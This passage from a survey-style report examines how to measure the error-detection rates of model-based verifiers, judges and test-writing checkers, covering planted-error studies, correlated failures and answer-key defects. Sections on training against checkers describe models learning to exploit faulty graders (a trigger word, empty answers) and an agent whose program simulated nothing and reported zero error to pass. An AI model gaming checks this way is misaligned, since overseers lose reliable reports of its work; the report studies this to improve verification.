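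He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the tables of two machine-learning papers. Some faults swapped the result of a new method with that of its rival, and others shifted a number just far enough to make the claim false. Two judges based on the model GPT-6 Luna, one of which could use a calculator, received the claim, its formal statement and the numbers, but not the location of the fault or the right verdict. Merging identical inputs left 504 distinct items, 19 of which were sound.

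| | ARATest | Judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, of 553 | 553 | 342 (62%) | 319 (58%) |
| Correct verdicts, of 504 | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| False alarms, of 19 controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict scoring rule, a judge got credit only for pointing to a comparison that the planted fault had affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. Counting those as catches would raise its detection rate from 62% to 85%. The higher rate is the relevant one for someone who only wants to know whether to believe the claim, but someone who has to repair the table needs the lower one.

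The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, as He and colleagues say, because with only 19 controls the upper limit on each method's false-alarm rate is about 15%. The faults also came from only two papers, so they are much less varied than one would expect from their number.

ARATest's perfect score depends on the formal statement being right. When He and colleagues tried the method on 243 claims from 33 collections of research material, they obtained a faithful statement linked to evidence for only 54, and the program could not check the other 189. It did find two numerical errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. The planted-error experiment is good evidence that the program applies its rule correctly and that the judges often miss simple reversals in a table. It does not show that the program or the judges would detect a badly designed experiment.

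### Reviewers of papers and software

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers with help from the model Claude. The best of the AI systems tested, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

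Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so more than 400 were unrelated to the planted errors. Some of these may describe real weaknesses in the original papers, and others may be wrong.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues inserted four kinds of error into papers from eight fields. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5 to read a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, found 71.6% of the errors. For faulty reasoning, the passage-by-passage method found 68.4% of errors, compared with 36.8% for a single request to review the whole paper. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims, creating 713 test cases. GPT-5, the best of five models, identified the error in 39.1% of cases when it could name ten candidate passages.

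These rates are hard to compare, partly because whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models found nearly everything, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, many of them deletions. A detection rate of 71% therefore applies only to one system on one set of errors, and a vendor can get a higher rate by choosing easier errors.

The largest experiment of this kind was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes how automatic systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real software for 63 planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and they patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The 86% is the combined rate for all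 seven teams, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities any one system would find. The rate also depends on counting the planted vulnerabilities correctly. DARPA first miscounted them as 70, which would have made the rate 77%.

### Estimating the errors that remain

The planted and real vulnerabilities in DARPA's competition could be used to estimate how many real ones the systems missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark 100 fish and release them. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, the marked fish seem to make up a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish.

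Planted errors can serve the same purpose as the marked fish. If a verifier finds 40 of 50 planted errors along with 12 real ones, it has detected 80% of the planted errors. If the same rate holds for real errors, there were 15 in all, and three remain. Applied to DARPA's figures, this method gives an estimate of about 21 real vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code, of which the systems missed only three. That estimate seems too low, probably because the real vulnerabilities were on average much harder to find than the planted ones.

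The method also works without planted errors if two reviewers check the same work separately. Say one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so presumably the second found half of all errors, and the total is about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Both assumptions tend to fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, 40 of them easy to find and 60 hard. Each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 42 in total, and about 33 of these are found by both. The formula gives 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53 errors. The reviewers have found 51 between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 49 do.

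Different language models miss some of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran their system with six models from different companies. Based on the models' individual detection rates, the six together would have found about 99% of the planted errors if their misses had been independent, but they found 83.3%. Agreement between models that miss the same errors therefore makes the remaining errors seem fewer than they are.

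Litvak suggests doing the calculation separately for each kind of error. If a verifier finds only 10% of the planted errors of some kind, the number of real ones it finds should be multiplied by ten. Litvak notes that this fails for kinds of error that no system can find, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

### Verifiers that write tests

Some model-based tools write a program to check the work instead of giving an opinion. Controls are especially important for these tools, because a mistaken check will reject the same correct work every time.

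Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used three small Python services, such as a room-booking system, with 46 planted faults. Code containing any of these faults passed a basic set of tests but failed a fuller, hidden one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service from a specification and also wrote its own tests. A fresh instance of the same model, without the first instance's reasoning, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. It also received up to six mutants that its tests had missed, so that it could add tests for them.

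The author's own tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, and the fresh verifier's tests detected 95.4%. In most cases where they differed, the author had written the code correctly but had not thought to test that behaviour. A verifier from another company detected 85.1%, the same as the author's own tests, but one pair of models is too little evidence to tell whether using a different vendor helps.

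Sion and April also ran every test on a correct version of each service. A "false oracle" is a test that fails there because it encodes a wrong idea of what the program should do. They first counted 7% to 11% of the verifiers' tests as false oracles, but 282 of the 323 tests in that count had failed because of a defect in the software that ran them. The corrected share was 0.7% to 2.3%.

Even a small share of false oracles can block a release, because one failing test is enough. If 0.7% of oracles are false and the errors are independent, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. After Sion and April corrected the defect, the verifier with the highest detection rate still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. They could not measure how often it would have blocked faulty programs, because the author model's finished programs were all correct.

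Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this skill on a larger scale in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked each model to write a program to tell valid solutions from invalid ones. They ran these programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. The valid ones included different ways of doing the same task, and the invalid ones included deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

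Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%, for a Youden index of 0.62. Yin and colleagues examined the records of nine models more closely and found that 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

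One such program, for a banking task, rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query. The model had tested the program before submitting it, but the solution it tested didn't use that query either. Controls should therefore include correct work that differs from the tester's own version. If every control is the untouched original, a checker that accepts only that version gets a perfect score.

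### Testing the checker with bad answers

Developers also use checkers to reward language models during training, so a checker that accepts wrong answers can teach a model to produce them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for such weaknesses by fuzzing, or feeding a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics answers, structured commands and code. The mathematics checker, for example, accepted the first number anywhere in an answer.

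The faulty checkers passed 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then repaired them one step at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's misses from 100 of 120 to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. Repairing in steps shows which errors each change catches, but the final count of zero misses applies only to the cases Ray generated.

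Ray also ran existing open-source checkers on some of the same cases. One passed 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers, all of which contained the right number in the text but did not present it as the final answer. Another passed none of 80 wrong commands, but it could not parse any of them. A checker that rejects everything in an unfamiliar format looks safe when tested only on wrong answers, but it would also reject correct work in that format.

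Deliberately bad checkers are also useful for testing the test cases themselves. Yin and colleagues ran dummy checkers that accepted everything, rejected everything or accepted only the reference solution, and required their test cases to expose all three. They also tested the checkers that came with the original benchmarks and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed errors. In 35 of those tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

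A miss rate measured on random planted errors would be far too low for an author that has learned, by training against the verifier, which errors it misses. In Ray's experiments, a simple search using only the rewards found a wrong answer that the faulty mathematics checker accepted within four attempts in all 100 trials.

### Are planted errors easier to find?

The main objection to these experiments is that planted errors differ from the mistakes people and models make. Mahmud tested this on 42 hardware designs. Each had a faulty version that a language model had produced while trying to write the design, and a mutant with one small automatic change. Twelve models reviewed both kinds. They missed the bug in 28 of 504 reviews of the model-written versions (5.6%) and in 9 of 504 reviews of the mutants (1.8%). The false-alarm rate on the correct designs was almost the same in both cases.

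All 504 verdicts on each kind of bug come from the same 42 designs, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the direction held for ten of the twelve models. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model-written bug sits in code generated to look right.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a far larger gap in code review, with an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. The synthetic bugs were short and familiar, and came one at a time. The five models also missed nearly all bugs that make a program slow, which reviewers often cannot spot without knowing how much data the program handles. F1 also falls when the models raise more false alarms or find genuine problems that the answer key leaves out, so the ratio of about 12 between the two scores is not a ratio of detection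 rates.

Planted errors can look realistic. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people experienced in Python tried to tell bugs written by a language model from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But bugs that look alike to people may differ in how often the verifier misses them, and finding out requires measuring the verifier on both kinds.

A poor result on planted errors is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. If a verifier misses a third of simple swaps in a table, it probably won't do better on subtle mistakes in the same table. The exception is a test like Litvak's, which uses errors chosen to be hard, so a verifier might do better on ordinary mistakes. A good result shows that the verifier can find these kinds of flaw in this kind of work, and the controls show how many false alarms it raises. This helps in comparing verifiers or noticing that an update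 has made one worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes another use for these results, which is to divide a verifier's miss rate on the author's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently.

### Reporting each class of error separately

Planted errors can also mislead if they come in the wrong proportions. Qodo, which sells a code-review tool, planted 580 issues in 100 real code changes and acknowledges that they may not match the defects developers naturally introduce. The table below shows the effect of wrong proportions on an imaginary verifier that detects each class of error at the same rate whether the errors are planted or real.

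| Class of error | Detection rate | Share of planted errors | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbol or number | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Missing case | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Misread requirement | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| All classes | | 74% detected | 47% detected |

A report that gives only the 74% total hides the problem. With the rates for each class, a company can recalculate the total for its own mix of errors or decide that people should keep checking whether the code fits the requirements.

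In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model found 11 of 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts and related files, while a set of fixed rules found all 27. The model found five of six errors in naming the reporting guidelines but only one of nine style errors and one of five errors in the code, so its total would have been much higher or lower with a different mix of defects.

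However, catching five out of six errors in a class is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, so the test needs the required number of items for each class the company wants to make a claim about. If nobody thought to plant a certain kind of error, the test gives no detection rate for it, however good the average is.

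## Tests on errors that authors really make

A tester can avoid planting errors by collecting work that an author has actually produced, using a stronger method to determine which items are flawed, and scoring the verifier against those labels. The test then contains the author's own errors in the proportions in which the author makes them, but someone has to determine whether each item is correct.

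### Finding out which items are flawed

The stronger method can be running the work, proving or disproving a property of it, or having experts examine it. None of these is infallible, but the method has to be clearly better than the verifier. If the labels come from a second model of about the same ability, the test measures how often the two models agree.

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) used no labels. It had one model propose results in economic theory and a model from another company try to refute them. The second model caught three false claims. Nobody checked the mathematics that survived, so the number of false claims the second model missed is unknown.

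A company can save labour by labelling only a sample of the passed work. Suppose a verifier flags 125 of 1,000 code changes and passes 875. Experts examine all 125 flagged changes and find that 80 are flawed, then examine 100 randomly chosen passed changes and find two flawed ones. At that rate, the verifier missed about 17 flawed changes among the 875 it passed, so it detected about 82% of all flawed changes. But two in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the detection rate could be as low as 56% or as high as 97%. To narrow the range, the experts would have to examine many more passed changes, most of which would turn out to be fine.

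### A judge that sees what happened when the code ran

One of the best results for a model-based verifier comes from *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), which tested AI agents that hunt for security vulnerabilities. In each of the 344 tasks, the agent had to write an input that triggered a known vulnerability in the Linux kernel or in one of two browser engines.

A crash doesn't prove that the agent succeeded, because some other bug may have caused it. The grading software therefore runs the input on the vulnerable version of the program, a version with the official fix, and the latest version. A language model reads the three outputs and a description of the target, then decides whether the crash came from the intended vulnerability.

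Lee and colleagues compared these verdicts with a manual review, which counted 464 real successes across six combinations of agent and model. The judge accepted 451 of these, a recall of 97.2%, and wrongly rejected the other 13. It also accepted four attempts that were not real successes, so 451 of its 455 acceptances were right, a precision of 99.1%.

Simple rules did far worse. One rule, which other benchmarks use, accepts an input only if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. It rejected 204 of the 464 real successes, in some cases because the fixed version still crashed on a neighbouring bug. A looser rule, which accepts any crash of the vulnerable version, accepted failures as successes. On one browser engine, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 42 tasks but hit the intended vulnerability in only 23.

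The judge's detection rate is the share of failed attempts that it rejects, and neither 99.1% nor 97.2% measures this. Many failed attempts never crashed the program and are easy to reject, while the difficult ones crash it through the wrong bug. The strongest agent, running GPT-5.5, produced ten of these difficult failures on Linux, and the judge accepted three. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, since the interval for the share accepted runs from about 7% to 65%. But they show that a verifier can be right in 99% of its acceptances and still miss a good share of the failures that crash the program through the wrong bug.

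The same manual review corrected the judge and supplied the reference labels, so any mistake that the judge and the reviewers shared would not appear in these figures.

### Verdicts from reading alone

Models do much worse when they have to work out from the code what a program will do. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (May 2026), Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues gave 14 models 500 questions about short C programs. For each question, the models had to judge whether a program had a certain property, such as always finishing or never writing outside its own memory, and in half of the cases it did. The programs came from a competition for formal verification tools, which had already established the answers.

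In the run that Bayer and colleagues analysed in detail, the models missed a flaw 1,069 times and raised 148 false alarms. Each model saw 250 flawed and 250 sound programs, so the miss rate was about 31% and the false-alarm rate about 4%. The ratio of about seven misses to one false alarm depends on that even split. Only about 20% of the programs in the full competition collection were flawed, and with that mix the same rates would give fewer than two misses for every false alarm.

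Detection rates varied widely around the average, from 39% of the violations for the weakest model to 92% for Claude Opus 4.7. Program length also affected detection. On programs of more than 100 lines, Opus 4.7 detected 83% and Mistral Large 3 detected 12.5%, down from 50% overall. Mistral Large 3 still passed 98.5% of the sound programs, so a test on sound programs alone would have made it look excellent.

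In 44% of the misses, the model overlooked the input that triggers the error. In another 27%, it noticed the problem but then dismissed it. For example, one program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte space. A model worked out both sizes correctly but concluded that the extra byte was harmless, although the task was only to check whether every write stayed within bounds. A company might avoid some of these misses by having the verifier report every violation and letting someone else judge the harm. The percentages are rough because Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, classified the misses.

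People wrote or chose these programs to challenge verification tools, and AI did not write any of them. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the study measures how well they judge code at a first reading and may understate how well they would do with more time.

A third result comes from mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500, a standard test set. The model accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. Gupta and Joshi report these as rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, but both percentages are shares of all 500 answers, not of the wrong or the right ones.

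The true rates must therefore be higher. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the miss rate was at least 168 ÷ 419, or 40%. At least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were right, and the false-alarm rate was at least 81 ÷ 332, or 24%.

### Why the results differ so much

| | *SEC-bench Pro* judge | 14 models on C programs | Judge on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier reads | Output of three runs | The code | The written answer |
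| Sound work it rejects | 2.8% | about 4% | at least 24% |
| Flawed work it passes | 4 cases in all | about 31% | at least 40% |

The program had already run, so the first judge only had to match a crash report to a description. The other judges had to work out the facts themselves, and overlooking one case is enough to produce a wrong pass.

The three studies also used different models and tasks, so this comparison can't prove that the evidence made the difference. Comparisons within a study are stronger. The judge in *SEC-bench Pro* made 17 errors on Linux and none on the browser engines, where crash reports are more precise and name the exact file and line. In the study of C programs, the same models missed far more on longer programs.

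A company can often improve a verifier by running the tests itself and giving the verifier the output. But a detection rate measured with that output does not apply when the verifier has to work without it.

These tests are also biased toward items that are easy to settle. Lee and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities that they could reproduce and that stopped working after the fix. Bayer and colleagues kept only programs that fit in one file of at most 400 lines. Companies often want a model-based verifier where no stronger method exists, for instance to check whether a requirements document has left something out. The test results may overstate how well a verifier does on such tasks.

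### When the answer key is wrong

Even an answer key that comes from running the work can contain mistakes. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (September 2026), Liu, Dai and colleagues asked AI agents to revive old scientific software and to build new versions of engineering programs. Hidden grading programs, none of which relied on a model's judgement, compared the results with the original software, established tools or reference programs that the researchers had written.

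Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the AI model in 27 of the 28 cases.

Some graders required more precision than the prescribed method could give. In another case, a reference program multiplied currency figures by a factor that was not in the instructions. The researchers noticed the error because three models independently produced the same figures, which differed from the answer key.

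The more serious of the two wrong acceptances came from a task to write a program that simulates fluid flow. One agent's program simulated nothing and instead evaluated formulas printed in the instructions, always reporting its own error as zero. After Liu and colleagues corrected the name of one output, the program passed every check, because the grader accepted the reported error without recomputing it. They withdrew an earlier claim that the test showed real skill at simulation.

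The count of 24 against two probably reflects how people find defects as much as how often each kind occurs. People investigate when a strong model fails an easy task, but usually not when a weak program passes, so wrong acceptances may be more common than the audit suggests.

Liu and colleagues recommend three checks that would also help when testing a verifier. The first is to solve each task by the prescribed method and see whether the result passes. The second is to inspect the answer key whenever several independent solutions agree with one another but not with the key. Such agreement does not prove the key wrong, since in one case four solutions agreed on a different figure and the key was right. The third is to recompute any figure that the work reports about itself.

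Model-based verifiers can help find mistakes in an answer key. In *TinyV* (2025), two language models rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found three questions whose stored answers were wrong. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) usefully sorts apparent false alarms into four groups: the flag is wrong, a stricter reader could defend it, the record does not settle the matter, or the work is flawed and the label is mistaken. One person sorted the 50 sampled cases, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

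Testers should also recheck a random sample of items on which the verifier and the key agree, since rechecking only the disagreements can raise the verifier's score but not lower it. If testers know the key's error rate, they can use a formula to correct the totals, as with any faulty labeller.

### Why the rate changes with the author

A detection rate depends on both the verifier and the author. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

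Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This is the drop that Gupta and Joshi cite. The comparison covered only problems that every answering model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

Researchers found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its answer looks sound. The rejection rate fell in nearly the same way for almost every verifier and in all three subjects.

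Suppose a weak author gets 40% of its answers wrong and a stronger one gets 15% wrong. With the miss rates above, about 13% of the weak author's answers are wrong and get through (0.40 × 0.32), compared with about 12% of the stronger author's (0.15 × 0.83). Switching to the stronger author therefore barely lowers the escape rate, but a company that still used the weak author's miss rate would expect it to fall to about 5%.

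The models in this experiment are from 2024 and 2025, and current verifiers would presumably do better on the same answers. But author models have improved too, and a company will usually want to use the best one available.

Harder problems did not consistently raise the miss rate, but they made the false-alarm rate much higher. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in this study wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The verifiers tended to work out their own solution first and reject any answer that differed from it, and on hard problems their own solution was often wrong.

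The rate at which a verifier catches errors can change even when the author, the task and the model stay the same. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* reports that model verifiers become more lenient when their input already contains earlier rounds of checking and repair. A company that tests its verifier on single items but uses it in long sessions may therefore overestimate how many errors the verifier catches.

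### When the author learns what the verifier accepts

The author can also change in response to the verifier, because developers train language models against verifiers. The model answers each question several times, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a systematic error depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word. In an October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi call a systematic wrong acceptance exploitable if the author can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

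With random errors, the Youden index (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) tells how much the author can learn. Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the verifier has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, a right answer earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong answer earns *m*. The difference is

(1 − *f*) − *m* = (1 − *m*) − *f*,

which is the Youden index. Training compares answers to the same question with one another, so only this difference matters. A verifier with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gives right answers an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.20. The signal is 0.75, three quarters of what a perfect verifier would give. At zero the author learns nothing from the verdicts, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

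Training can work despite a large amount of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, developers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which leaves an index of 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. At 50%, where the index is zero, it learned nothing. The index doesn't fully predict the result, since another model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

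Exploitable errors are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums with decimals, using a checker that was correct except for one added fault. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Accuracy after training was 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the faulty one accepted one such word, and 0.6% when it accepted another. The model could add the first word to an otherwise normal solution, but the second led it to imitate the output of a computer program and make up the number.

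The wrong-acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict whether a checker would ruin the training. A checker can wrongly accept very few of the untrained model's answers and still ruin the training, because the model learns to give the rare kind of answer that the checker wrongly accepts. When a checker instead wrongly rejected answers, for example by refusing a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as accurate as with a correct checker.

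Consulting a fully correct checker at every tenth training step turned a lasting loss into a delay, but preventing collapse required consulting it at every second step. Even then, the model kept using the word that had once earned it a reward.

The same thing happens with faults that nobody put in on purpose. In one study in the survey, a model trained against a language model judge gave mostly empty answers in five of ten training runs, because the judge accepted them. Cai and colleagues trained each of four small models twice, once with a rule-based checker and once with a language model as judge. All four did worse on average with the judge, and one did worse than it had before training.

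A model trained against a checker that accepts some wrong answers does not always learn to exploit those errors. When one researcher trained a model on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs, the training reward rose by about eight points but accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. The model apparently did not learn a general way to exploit the faulty tests.

Even without training, an author can come to fit its verifier by revising its work until the verifier passes it, since each attempt is another chance at a wrong pass. If the verifier has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in each new attempt, and the author never produces correct work, the chance of a wrong pass within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A miss rate measured on first attempts will therefore underestimate how often such a system ends in a wrong pass.

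### What to test, and when to test again

A rate measured on natural errors is good evidence only for conditions like those of the test. The test items should come from the author model that the company will use, on tasks of the same kind, length and difficulty as in daily work. The verifier should be the same version that the company will use, with the same instructions and supporting evidence. If the author model revises its work after a rejection, the test should include the revised versions.

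How much of the test a company has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Can the company reuse its labelled items? |
|---|---|
| The verifier's model, instructions or evidence | Yes, it can run the new verifier on the same items |
| The author's model | No, it needs new work by the new author |
| The kind or difficulty of the tasks | No, it needs items from the new tasks |
| The author has trained against the verifier | No, it needs work from after the training |

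Old test items are still useful for comparing versions of the verifier, but a good result on them is weak evidence that the verifier will catch a new author's errors if those errors look different.

Retesting also takes more work as authors improve, because a company has to label more output to find the same number of flaws. A better author's errors may also be harder for the verifier to catch, which would make the old detection rate least reliable when measuring a new one requires the most labeling. A company might reasonably test the new author on the author's hardest tasks, where errors are more common, as long as it doesn't apply the result to all of the author's work.

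For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the author's output at the start and end, and reporting a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward. They concede that evidence of drifting error rates is so far limited for verifiers that have a reference answer, and that much of it comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training. But in one study of medical answers, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training under a weak judge. There was no such trend under a stronger judge.

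## Whether author and verifier miss the same errors

A company that tests its verifier on the author's own errors can count directly how much flawed work gets through. Many companies will instead know how often the author makes errors and what share of planted errors the verifier misses. Multiplying these two figures gives the correct rate at which flawed work gets through only if the verifier misses the author's errors as often as it misses the planted ones.

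### Why two error rates do not give the escape rate

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model in which programs that different teams write separately still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem applies the model to an author and a verifier.

For each task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes a mistake, and let *t*(*x*) be the chance that the verifier misses the mistake if there is one. If only the difficulty of the task links the two, a flaw in task *x* escapes with probability *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). The escape rate is the average of this product over all tasks. By definition, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when both quantities tend to be high on the same tasks. Therefore

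escape rate = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

Suppose that half of a company's tasks are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's flaw rate | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Verifier's miss rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Flawed and passed | 0.2% | 9% | 4.6% |

In 1,000 tasks the author makes 100 mistakes, 90 of them in hard tasks. The verifier misses one of the ten mistakes in easy tasks and 45 of the 90 in hard ones, so 4.6% of the work is flawed and gets through. Multiplying the author's average error rate of 10% by the verifier's average miss rate of 30% gives only 3%, and the remaining 1.6 percentage points are the covariance. The verifier misses 46% of the author's mistakes but would miss only 30% of mistakes planted evenly across the tasks. Dividing 46% by 30% gives a coincident-failure ratio of 1.53.

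The two averages alone put only loose limits on the escape rate. With an average flaw rate of 10% and an average miss rate of 30%, it could be anywhere from zero, if the author made mistakes only where the verifier never misses them, to 10%, if the author made mistakes only where the verifier always misses them. The ratio can also fall below 1. If the verifier in the example missed 50% of flaws in easy tasks and 10% in hard ones, 1.4% of the work would be flawed and passed, and the ratio would be 0.47. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods could, in principle, produce failures that overlap less than independent ones would.

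The author and verifier in the table are alike only in that they struggle with the same tasks. If both are built on one language model, they may also misread a task in the same way. Suppose this raises the verifier's miss rate on the author's flaws in hard tasks from 50% to 80%. The escape rate is then 7.3%, and the ratio is about 2.4. Ghanem expects something like this, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw presumably rates it as unlikely to be wrong. This is plausible, and testing it requires separating shared habits from shared difficulty. A company can try to reduce shared habits by switching to another model, but hard tasks may be hard for that model too.

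### How to measure the ratio

Ghanem proposes a test on items with known flaws, some made by the author and others planted independently, together with sound items as controls. The tester measures the author's flaw rate on its own work, the verifier's miss rate on the planted flaws, and the share of the author's work that is flawed and passed. The ratio is

escape rate ÷ (author's flaw rate × miss rate on planted flaws).

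The author's flaw rate cancels out, which leaves the verifier's miss rate on the author's flaws divided by its miss rate on planted ones.

Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of error, with a confidence interval. A verifier may fail independently of the author on memory errors, for example, but share the author's mistakes about which users may see which records. Estimating each ratio precisely takes many flaws. If a verifier misses 46 of 100 flaws by the author and 30 of 100 planted ones, the ratio is 1.53, with a 95% interval from about 1.06 to 2.21. If a class has only 20 flaws of each kind and the verifier misses nine of the author's and six of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, but the interval runs from about 0.66 to 3.4. That result is compatible both with independence and with a verifier that misses the author's flaws three times as often as planted ones.

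The ratio also depends on where the planted flaws come from. The models in Mahmud's test of hardware designs missed model-written bugs about three times as often as planted ones, but the planted bugs may have been easier to see. A tester can reduce this problem by planting flaws in the tasks where the author tends to make mistakes. In the example above, planting flaws only in the hard tasks would give a miss rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.92. The tester can also compare the verifier's results on real flaws by two different authors.

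Ghanem's paper defines the ratio but reports no measurement of it. Ghanem hypothesizes that the ratio exceeds 1 when author and verifier share a model, and explains which results would refute this.

### Programs that fail together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program from one specification, without communicating. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then all of them ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

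Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Clusters of programs with identical failures included different agents and programming languages.

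Much of the overlap comes from two of the 15 launch conditions, which depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Some other failures happened because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority vote as its output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence that redundancy helps even when failures are correlated.

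One bad program accounts for most of that average. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, about 31% of the groups of three include at least two programs with that mistake and fail on all 419 inputs. Voting therefore works well against rare errors particular to one program, but it barely reduces a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

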